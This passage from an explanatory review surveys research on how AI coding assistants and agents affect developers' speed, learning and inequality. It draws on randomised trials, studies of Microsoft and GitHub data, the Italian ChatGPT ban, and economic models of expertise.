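The tools and working conditions differed too. In 2022, Copilot suggested the next few lines, which a developer could ignore with almost no effort. A chatbot or an early agent takes longer to instruct and returns more code to check. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out large gains on small new projects, in unfamiliar code, or from better models.

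### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers in METR's experiment predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they still thought it had cut that time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. One possible reason is that AI can make work feel easier without making it quicker. Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, though the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

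People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in the first Copilot experiment thought it had saved them about 35% of their time, but the measured saving was 56%. Their task was short and the AI could do most of it, whereas METR's developers had to check and rework the AI's code in huge projects. The time spent on checking and reworking may be easier to forget.

*Findings from Microsoft’s 3-week study on Copilot use*, an article by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that Microsoft developers who used Copilot regularly came to enjoy it more and rate it as more useful. However, automatic records of their coding time and pull requests showed no significant change. The researchers suggested that three weeks may have been too short for people to become proficient.

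Despite these results, developers' own estimates may sometimes be right. Developers may also have good reason to like the tools, since work that takes as long but is less tiring is still an improvement for them.

### Repeating the trial a year later

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

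METR (2026) calls these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so its estimates are probably too low.

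Several other problems made the figures hard to interpret:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI.
- Some developers didn't finish tasks when they had to do them by hand, and one finished none of them. If those were the hardest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look quicker than it is.
- Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many minutes to count for each task.

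The new recruits' estimated time saving was smaller than the original developers', which is puzzling because they worked on more varied projects, including the smaller and newer ones where the first trial suggested AI would help most. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, or the most enthusiastic users of AI on new projects may have chosen not to take part.

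METR concludes that AI probably speeds up experienced developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. This fits the change from a 19% slowdown to an estimated 18% time saving for the returning developers, though six of the original 16 didn't return.

Researchers could instead randomise people rather than tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Researchers could also give everyone a fixed task, as in the first Copilot experiment, but that would lose the realism that made METR's trial valuable.

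### Coding agents at Microsoft

A company can avoid the problem of unwilling participants by letting developers choose whether to use a tool and observing the results, but then it loses random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) took this approach at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. In early 2026, tens of thousands of engineers there had access to Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI or both. They already had the ordinary Copilot, so the study measures what agents add to an assistant.

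The researchers selected engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged otherwise, based on the output of colleagues who never used either agent. Over the next four months, the early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same test on a date in October 2025, before the rollout, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false gains.

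Adopters could still have differed from other engineers in January in ways they hadn't in October, for example if they were starting a busy project and wanted help with it. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the same figure from a randomised trial would be.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a coding agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. The 50% figure calls for particular caution, because someone who uses an agent on five days was at work and coding all week, while the weeks without an agent include holidays and weeks full of meetings. The researchers treat this pattern as an association.

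The gains by experience differ from those in the Copilot trials. In weeks with three days of use, mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests, while junior engineers and senior managers both gained more. Gains by time at the company were also smallest in the middle, and were largest for people in their first year. But new staff also speed up as they settle in, and leaving out anyone with less than six months at the company may not have been enough to remove this effect.

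Junior engineers were slower to try the agents, however. Their odds of trying Copilot CLI were 13% to 14% lower than for mid-level engineers, while the odds for engineers one grade above mid-level were 22% higher. In the 2022 trial, newer staff had been keener on Copilot. One engineer in an internal survey thought that agents suited senior developers, who can divide up the work and check the results, and worried that juniors "don't know what they don't know". Juniors who did use the agents still had larger gains in merged changes than mid-level colleagues, but that count doesn't show whether they understood what they merged.

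Having colleagues who used an agent was the best predictor of trying one. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under their manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks. This could be because colleagues learn from one another, or because similar people work together.

The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They found 25% more pull requests in weeks when developers used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft didn't assign the tools at random, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the two. The study has the advantage of company records that show who used the tools, whereas a worldwide study of code on GitHub, for example, has to infer AI use from the code itself.

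### How the setting and the measure change the answer

In May 2026 Maier and colleagues combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity, including the Copilot trials and METR's 2025 trial. They converted the results to Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, but results varied across studies far more than chance would explain.

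| Where the study took place | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, with set tasks | 0.73 s.d. |
| Companies | 0.19 s.d. (not significant) |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 s.d. (not significant) |

An effect of 0.73 standard deviations would move a developer from the 50th to about the 77th percentile. Differences in setting explain about 36% of the variation between studies. A review of many kinds of work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues finds a similar but weaker pattern, with gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments.

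All seven laboratory studies timed people, while most studies in companies and open-source projects counted commits or lines of code. The difference between 0.73 and 0.19 could therefore come partly from what researchers measured rather than the setting. Maier and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and with 14 studies they probably couldn't have done it well.

The estimated gain in the Copilot trials depends on the measure. Using Copilot raised pull requests by 26%, commits by 14% and builds by 38%, though the increase in commits wasn't statistically significant. Maier and colleagues used commits wherever they were available, so their analysis includes the smallest of the three estimates. That choice is defensible, but readers who know the trials for the 26% figure would not expect it.

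In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a November 2026 review of research on AI coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. Because the studies' measures overlap so little, two studies can reach different results without contradicting each other.

Studies in the meta-analysis with a lower risk of bias found smaller effects, averaging 0.08 s.d. compared with 0.50 for the rest, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.089). Effects also did not differ significantly between students, experienced developers and mixed groups. The analysis therefore doesn't confirm that beginners gain most, but it had too few studies of each group to rule it out.

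Maier and colleagues also recalculated the average gain as they added each study in order of publication, and it stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The evidence for this is weak, because a running average changes slowly even if the newest studies differ, and the mix of studies also changed. None of the productivity studies tested the agents of 2026.

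### Do people who code with AI learn less?

A tool that helps newcomers most could still harm them if they finish their tasks without learning how the code works. Maier and colleagues combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants, and found no significant effect of AI on exam results overall. Students who could use AI in the exam scored 0.76 s.d. higher than students taught without it. When nobody could use AI in the exam, students taught with it did about as well as those taught without it (−0.06 s.d., interval −0.36 to 0.24), so on average they didn't learn noticeably more or less.

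In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a more closely observed experiment through Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' programming experience.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

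The group with AI scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe this gap as 17%, as does Anthropic in its summary, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. People without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

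In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, the AI group wasn't significantly faster (p = 0.39). The time limit hides some of the difference, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI had saved significant time, but those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main experiment, and the advantage mostly disappeared. This suggests that AI saved much of the time in the pilot by supplying routine details that a short reference sheet could also provide.

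The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they used the chatbot:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
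| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged roughly 66%. The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. Asking for explanations added little time. People who asked only about concepts averaged 22 minutes, 2.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

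But the researchers randomised only access to the chatbot, not how people used it. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well with any tool. The groups are also tiny, so one very good or bad quiz score could change the average for a group of two or three. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, a trial would have to tell randomly chosen people to do it, or give them a chatbot that explains before it writes code.

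The participants also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. People who expected to use Trio the next day might have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember weeks later. In a trial with university students that Lobentanzer cites, those who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it.

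Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because a person who hands over a whole task may never have to think about what to ask. They haven't tested this, since their experiment used a chatbot. It would also be hard to test online. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers got a control group that worked without AI only after they switched to a platform that recorded people's screens.

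## What does published code show about who uses AI and who gains?

Code published online suggests that newcomers use AI more than experienced developers but gain less from it. In the company trials of Copilot, by contrast, newer staff seemed to gain most. The main evidence from published code comes from Daniotti et al. (2026), who estimated in *Science* how much of the code that 160,097 developers published between 2019 and 2024 came from AI.

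The code is on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. GitHub records who made each commit and when, so researchers can follow the same people for years without recruiting them. But AI use is not randomly assigned among these people. Until coding agents arrived, GitHub also had little record of AI use, because code that a developer accepts from Copilot or pastes from ChatGPT looks like any other code.

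### Training a program to spot AI's code

Daniotti et al. built a classifier to judge whether a person or AI had written a piece of code. They limited it to functions written in the programming language Python. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as converting a date from one format to another.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained the classifier on functions whose origin they knew. They took human-written functions from GitHub code from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and added functions from test collections for 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change. A preprint of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), reports 4,000 human-written examples.

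For the AI examples, one language model described each human-written function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. Because the two functions in each pair do the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write code rather than in what the code does.

The classifier is based on GraphCodeBERT, an existing model that turns a function into a list of numbers reflecting its words, comments and how values pass between its variables. The researchers added a final step that converts those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. They trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. For a randomly chosen pair of one AI function and one human function from the test set, the classifier gives the AI function the higher probability about 96% of the time.

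Even a good classifier gives a misleading total if nobody corrects for its mistakes. Daniotti et al. used this formula:

AI share = (share flagged as AI − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human functions that the classifier wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of AI functions it catches. In a hypothetical example, if it wrongly flags 10% of human functions, catches 90% of AI functions and flags 33% of the functions on GitHub, the estimated AI share is (33 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or about 29%.

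This correction depends on both error rates being the same on GitHub as in the test, which is hard to check. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 15% of human-written functions, perhaps because people had begun to write more like AI, the true share would be 24%. If instead it caught only 70% of AI-written functions, the true share would be 38%.

The second kind of error seems more likely, because developers often edit what AI gives them, while the AI-written training examples were unedited. Daniotti et al. found that the classifier also recognised code from models released after their data ended and code from real chatbot conversations, but somewhat less accurately.

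The estimates also change over time as expected. The AI share was about zero in 2020, then jumped after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A classifier that detected only gradual changes in style would be unlikely to produce jumps at those times.

### How much code AI wrote in six countries

In their preprint, Daniotti et al. applied the classifier to 5 million functions from about 31 million commits. They covered 100,097 developers in the United States and a random sample of 2,000 per year in each of five other countries, or 60,000 over six years. They took locations from GitHub profiles, which closely matched locations derived from internet addresses. They kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so a few lines of AI code in an old function don't count.

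| Country | AI-written share of Python functions, preprint (December 2024) | Published article (end of 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23–24% |
| France | 23.2% | 23–24% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | behind the other four |
| China | 11.7% | behind the other four |

The American share was about 5% in 2022, according to Frank Neffke, one of the researchers, in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The United States has kept its early lead, but by a shrinking margin. India started late and had nearly caught up with Germany and France by the end of 2024.

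These rankings differ from those for AI use in general. In Microsoft's figures, a much larger share of people use generative AI in France than in the United States, but American developers published more AI-written code. Many French users may be asking chatbots for help with letters or homework, which the count of Python functions doesn't include.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. Many Chinese programmers publish on a rival site, Gitee, and those who use GitHub may not be typical. The preprint's AI training examples also came only from OpenAI's models, so the classifier may have missed more of the code that Chinese models wrote. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China, which probably reduces AI use there.

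None of the six countries is in the World Bank's low-income group, and India is the only lower-middle-income one. The study therefore can't show how much AI-written code developers publish in places such as Kenya or Malawi.

### Newcomers, veterans, women and men

American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those with the most years on the site. Experience here means time since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so someone who had programmed at a bank for 20 years and opened an account last month would count as a newcomer.

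In the preprint's analysis, developers' years on GitHub explained less than 1% of the variation in how much they used AI, so they are a poor guide to any one person's use. Some of that variation is error in measuring each person's use, but many veterans evidently use AI heavily and many newcomers barely use it.

Daniotti et al. found no difference in generative AI use between men and women, whereas most earlier surveys had found that women use it less. They guessed gender from first names. In the preprint, men's AI share was 1.5 percentage points lower than women's, which is within the margin of error. The result applies only to women who already publish Python code.

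### Comparing developers with their earlier selves

Heavy users of AI might have published more code than other people anyway, so Daniotti et al. compared each developer with the same person in other quarters, using a fixed-effects regression. In the preprint, the equation for commits is:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The developer effect controls for anything about a person that stays the same, such as talent or habits. The quarter effect controls for anything that changes for everyone at once, such as a slow holiday season. β therefore measures how strongly a developer's commits in a quarter are linked to the share of their code that AI writes, with both compared to that developer's usual levels.

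The researchers estimated each developer's AI share from a moving average over eight functions and matched each commit to the window nearest in time. The published article reports that going from no AI to the American average of 29% is associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. If the relationship is linear, a developer who went from no AI to having it write everything would make about 12% more commits.

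The estimate was similar for commits that change several files and for commits that add a new library, which is a package of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts or querying a database.

Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain. At 29% AI use, they made 6.2% more commits, while the effect for early-career developers wasn't statistically significant. The preprint had reported that newcomers used AI more and suggested that, other things being equal, this would narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers. The published article finds that newcomers did not gain more from AI despite using it more.

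| | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | over 30 million |
| AI share, newest GitHub users | 41% | 37% |
| AI share, most experienced users | 28% | 27% |
| Extra commits at average American AI use | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Extra new combinations of libraries | 3.5% | 2.7% |

Daniotti et al. estimated all of these gains from the American developers only. They used the other 60,000 developers to estimate how quickly AI spread in each country, but not how much it helped. The study doesn't show whether a developer in Bangalore gains as much from the same amount of AI as one in Boston.

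Developers who used more AI also combined libraries in more new ways, with a 2.7% increase at 29% AI use. Since each library tends to serve a particular purpose, a new combination suggests that the developer is building a different kind of software. The result held when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so it is unlikely that AI was simply inserting obscure packages. Again, only experienced developers showed the effect.

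### How far to trust the 3.6%

Developers choose when to use AI, and the reasons for that choice may also affect how much they publish. Someone starting a new project has a lot of routine code to write, which suits AI, and also makes many commits. Someone maintaining an old project may write little routine code and make few commits. The whole difference in commits would then appear in the regression as an effect of AI. The opposite could happen if beginners use AI mostly when they are stuck. They would publish less in the quarters when they used AI most, and a real benefit might not show up in the estimate.

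The preprint includes a placebo test that runs the same regression on data from before 2022. Any AI use the classifier detected in that period was almost certainly a false alarm, and these false alarms had no statistically significant link with output. This is evidence that the main result doesn't come from the classifier mistaking productive people's style for AI. The test can't show whether people choose to use AI when they are busy, because hardly anyone could use it before 2022.

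Errors in measuring a person's AI use should make the estimated effect too small. If AI writes 29% of someone's functions, a random sample of eight will often contain one or four that AI wrote, which is 13% or 50%. This noise makes the link between AI use and output look weaker than it is. Daniotti et al. found that the effects grew substantially when they corrected for it.

Noise could also explain some of the gap between experienced and early-career developers. People who publish little code take longer to write eight functions, so the average mixes periods when they used AI with periods when they didn't. If early-career developers publish less, their gains would be harder to detect. The researchers' summary also relies on one effect being significant and the other not, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two effects differ. If both groups counted equally in the average, a 6.2%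 gain for experienced developers and a 3.6% gain overall would imply a gain of about 1% for early-career developers.

More commits don't necessarily mean more finished work, since AI might lead people to commit in smaller steps or to commit code that soon needs fixing. Daniotti et al. leave the effect on quality to future research and point out that resolved issues or test coverage would be better measures.

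The study also covers only public Python code. Many professionals write most of their code in private company projects, so a rise in their public commits could mean that AI made them faster, or that it gave them more free time for a hobby project. Python accounts for only about 17% of the code on GitHub, and AI may help more or less in other languages. The American figure resembles what Microsoft and Amazon have reported for their own code, which suggests that public Python code isn't very unusual.

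Other evidence suggests that a gain of 3.6% is plausible. The preprint cites two studies of Copilot's gradual release that found increases of about 5.5% in commits and 6% in merged pull requests. In the company trials, using Copilot raised commits by 14%. The 3.6% estimate is lower than these figures, as one would expect if errors in measuring AI use reduced it.

Daniotti et al. also estimated that the gain was worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year, which is 3.6% of the $637 billion to $1,063 billion they think the US spends annually on programming work. The preprint gave $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion, partly because its estimate of spending was lower. If AI helped only with Python, the figure would fall to $4 billion to $6 billion. These estimates all assume that an extra commit is worth as much as an average one, which is doubtful if AI makes it easier to write code that nobody needs.

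### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there for four weeks. Italian developers suddenly lost access however busy they were, which makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from people's reasons for using it. Two teams used the ban to study GitHub activity and reached opposite conclusions about newer developers.

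Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tracked more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it, stopping there because the Easter holiday began the next day. They recorded whether each user produced anything each day, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries.

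Overall, Italy's ChatGPT ban made no significant difference to how much Italian users produced. But those with accounts created in 2017 or later became more productive during the ban. Their chance of publishing some work on a given day rose by about two percentage points from an average of 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users produced about as much as before, though there is weak evidence that they closed fewer reported issues.

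Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes slowed down less experienced developers. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also simply have been a distraction. Both explanations concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, which made far more programming mistakes than current models do.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy banned ChatGPT to four weeks after the ban ended. The combined number of new projects, commits and pull requests fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Output fell most among less experienced developers, which implies that ChatGPT had been narrowing the gap between them and more experienced developers.

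For experienced developers, access to ChatGPT mattered more for other activities. They reviewed more code, reported more problems, joined more discussions and adopted new programming languages faster. Across all developers, the use of new languages fell by 8.4% during the ban, and reviews, reports and discussions rose by 9.6% once it ended.

Differences in the length of the studies may explain part of the disagreement. Without ChatGPT, a beginner might finish and publish half-done work in the first few days, but over a month might get stuck more often and start fewer projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the boost peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, which fits this account. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software takes shape over repeated rounds of design, coding and testing, so a few days can't show the whole effect.

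Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did in a week. About nine tenths of that count was commits.

Neither result is very secure, because both rest on one ban in one country, and anything else that changed for Italian developers in April 2023 would affect the estimates. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no such pattern when they applied their method to the week before the ban and to the run-up to Easter 2022, which makes a coincidence less likely.

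The ban also did not cut off all access to AI tools. Copilot and rival chatbots still worked, and searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped. Many developers probably hadn't been using ChatGPT before the ban. The effect on those who did lose it was therefore probably larger than either study's average, whether positive or negative.

### Counting code from agents

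The country comparison by Daniotti et al. ends in 2024, before most developers had coding agents. Agents are easier to count than assistants because many leave traces in a project. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as a co-author, and other agents leave settings files.

By mid-October 2025, between 15% and 19% of GitHub projects had traces of coding agents, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Agents had helped with only a few commits in some of these projects and with most commits in others. *Agentic Much?* (2026) finds that commits made with agents are larger than those by people alone, and that developers use agents mostly to add features and fix bugs.

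Amplifying (2026), a small research group that tracks coding agents, found signs of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests it sampled, as of 1 December 2026. This can't be compared directly with the 2025 estimate, which counts projects. A project can have thousands of pull requests, but it is counted if it has even one agent commit.

Surveys show much higher use. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. The gap between 90% of professionals and 18% of pull requests likely has several causes. Public projects include many by students and hobbyists, and someone who uses an agent every day may still write some changes by hand. Developers can also remove an agent's signature, so counts of signatures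 are a minimum.

These counts don't show agent use by country. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) uses the same survey to compare regions and levels of seniority. It relies on developers' own estimates of how much of their code agents write, so its results don't directly continue the classifier's 2024 figures.

### What changes when a developer starts using an agent

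An assistant is most useful to people who can already read the code it suggests, whereas an agent can write, run and correct code in a language its user barely knows. Quispe and Xu (2026) argue in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that agents should therefore let people deliver working software in more programming languages.

Their model treats this as a decision about whether a project is worth the effort. Suppose a Python programmer has an idea for an app that needs Swift, a language used for iPhone software, and the app is worth 5 units of effort to the programmer. Learning enough Swift to build it alone would take 8 units, and a chatbot that suggests Swift code would save little because the programmer couldn't judge or adapt it. Directing an agent and checking the result takes 4, so the app becomes worth building. An app worth 3 still wouldn't be, and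 the programmer would have built one worth 9 without an agent, so in this example agents change the outcome only for apps worth between 4 and 8.

Quispe and Xu tested this on 5,346 developers, using GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. They dated each person's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as co-author. They then compared 2,813 people who started between April and September 2025 with 2,533 who started later, using the later group's data only from the months before its members adopted the tool.

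| Monthly activity per developer | Average before adoption | Increase in the month of adoption | Increase two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages used | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Languages new to the developer | 0.3 | 1.2 | none |
| Commits | 10.7 | 35.1 | 12.1 |

The averages before adoption are low because they include months without any public work. The jump in new languages is large, but most of it fades within two months, and the estimates are close to zero by the second half of the first year. The number of new languages would fall back anyway, since a person can try a language for the first time only once.

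Part of the jump comes from the method, because the commit that marks adoption often contains a new language. When Quispe and Xu excluded the languages in that first commit, about two thirds of the rise in new languages remained. When they excluded every commit that named Claude, about two thirds of the rise in all languages remained. The remaining commits may still contain AI-written code, because developers can delete the signature.

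As in Daniotti et al.'s study, the main problem is that people choose when to adopt AI. A developer might install Claude Code because a new project requires an unfamiliar language. The language and the agent would then appear together even if the developer would have managed without the agent. Activity rose slightly in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation. Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations and suggest that a change in price or a regional rollout of free access would provide a better test.

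Their sample also leaves out people who gave up on the tool early, because it includes only developers with at least five commits co-authored by Claude. Xu works for GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code, and Quispe spent the summer of 2026 there as a research associate.

When they adopted AI, specialists, who had used few programming languages, took up more new ones than generalists, who had used many. Quispe and Xu split developers into more active and less active halves by their commits before adoption, then compared specialists with generalists within each half. In the more active half, specialists began 0.98 new languages in the month of adoption and generalists began 0.30. In the less active half, the figures were 2.39 and 1.02. A general burst of activity wouldn't obviously favour specialists, though they also have more languages left to try.

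Less active developers had larger gains than more active ones, but Quispe and Xu don't conclude that agents help weaker programmers more. GitHub has little history for people who rarely publish, so a language they have used for years at work can look new. Quispe and Xu also don't claim that developers learned the new languages. Someone who publishes a Swift app by directing an agent may still be unable to fix it without one.

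## Why does AI narrow gaps in some work and widen them in others?

AI tends to narrow gaps when it can do a task almost unaided, because weaker workers can then hand in work about as good as the AI's. It tends to widen them when people have to judge its output, because some people judge much better than others. The time people spend instructing and checking AI can also narrow or widen gaps. These explanations fit most of the experiments so far, but some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from other things, like how researchers chose participants and measured their work.

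### How AI can shrink or stretch a gap

The numbers in this part are invented to show how each explanation works.

Suppose AI can write a report that scores 70 out of 100. A worker who would have scored 40 hands in the AI's report and gets 70, while one who would have scored 80 ignores it and still gets 80. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. The weaker worker may not have learned anything, and could score 40 again without the AI.

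Now suppose the AI only makes suggestions, and the worker has to choose one. A good choice adds 20 points and a bad one subtracts 10. Someone who chooses well 80% of the time gains 14 points on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10), while someone who chooses well 20% of the time loses 4 (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10). The gap between them grows by 18 points, even though both had the same suggestions. People break even if they choose well one time in three, because one good choice makes up for two bad ones.

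Prompting and review can cancel out the time that AI saves. If AI saves an expert 15 minutes of writing on a one-hour task but adds 20 minutes of prompting and review, the task takes 65 minutes. A newcomer might need two hours for the same task without AI and save 50 minutes with it, because the AI explains things the expert already knows. With the same 20 minutes of prompting and review, the newcomer finishes in 90 minutes, and the gap between the two falls from 60 minutes to 25. But newcomers may also be slower at reviewing. If prompting and review take the newcomer an hour, the task takes 130 minutes and the gap grows to 65.

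### Does AI replace expertise or make it more valuable?

Economists ask whether a technology substitutes for expertise, by doing what the expert would have done, or complements it, by doing other parts of the job or giving the expert more to work with. Expertise matters less in the first case and more in the second. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, contrast two economists' views on this question. David Autor has suggested that generative AI could let people with less training do work that used to require a lot of it, while Daron Acemoglu has warned that the effects may be smaller and less equal.

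The same technology can narrow gaps in some work and widen them in other work. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare American accounting clerks and inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018, when computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks mostly lost easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept problem-solving tasks. Inventory clerks mostly lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

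| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that pay rises and employment falls when computers take over the easy part of a job, because fewer people can do what remains. If computers take over the hard part instead, more people qualify and pay falls. Across 303 occupations, the expertise required by the tasks each job lost or gained predicted changes in pay and employment in the way the theory suggests. Accounting clerks' average pay rose, for example, though this may partly be because lower-paid clerks left. The data end before generative AI.

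The theory implies that weaker workers can catch up in output and still lose out in pay, because more people can now do their job. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish five kinds of technological change, including "expertise-leveling", and consider only technology that creates new tasks unambiguously good for workers. The economist Joshua Gans objects that their paper leaves unclear what "pro-worker" AI is.

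*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) offers a more direct explanation of why experiments disagree. In its model, a job has two tasks, output depends on doing both well, and AI can do one of them. Workers use the AI only if it is better at that task than they are.

Here is an invented example. A weaker worker has a skill of 40 at both tasks and a stronger one has 80 at both. Output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together, so the workers start at 40 and 80. AI then takes over the first task:

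| AI's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 53 | 80 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 57 | 80 | 23 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 80 | 113 | 33 | 1.4 |
| 320 | 113 | 160 | 47 | 1.4 |

Until the AI's skill reaches 80, only the weaker worker uses it, and the gap shrinks. After that both use it, and the stronger worker gains more because they are still better at the second task. The gap eventually exceeds the original 40. So researchers who find that AI narrows the gap today could find that a better model widens it. But the ratio doesn't widen again in this example, so the result depends on whether researchers compare amounts or percentages, as it did in the Kenyan trial.

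AI can also widen the gap from the start if workers are good at different things. Suppose the stronger worker has a skill of 100 at analysis and 25 at writing, while the weaker one has 25 at analysis and 64 at writing. Their outputs are 50 and 40. An AI with a writing skill of 49 helps only the stronger worker, whose output rises to 70, and the gap grows from 10 to 30.

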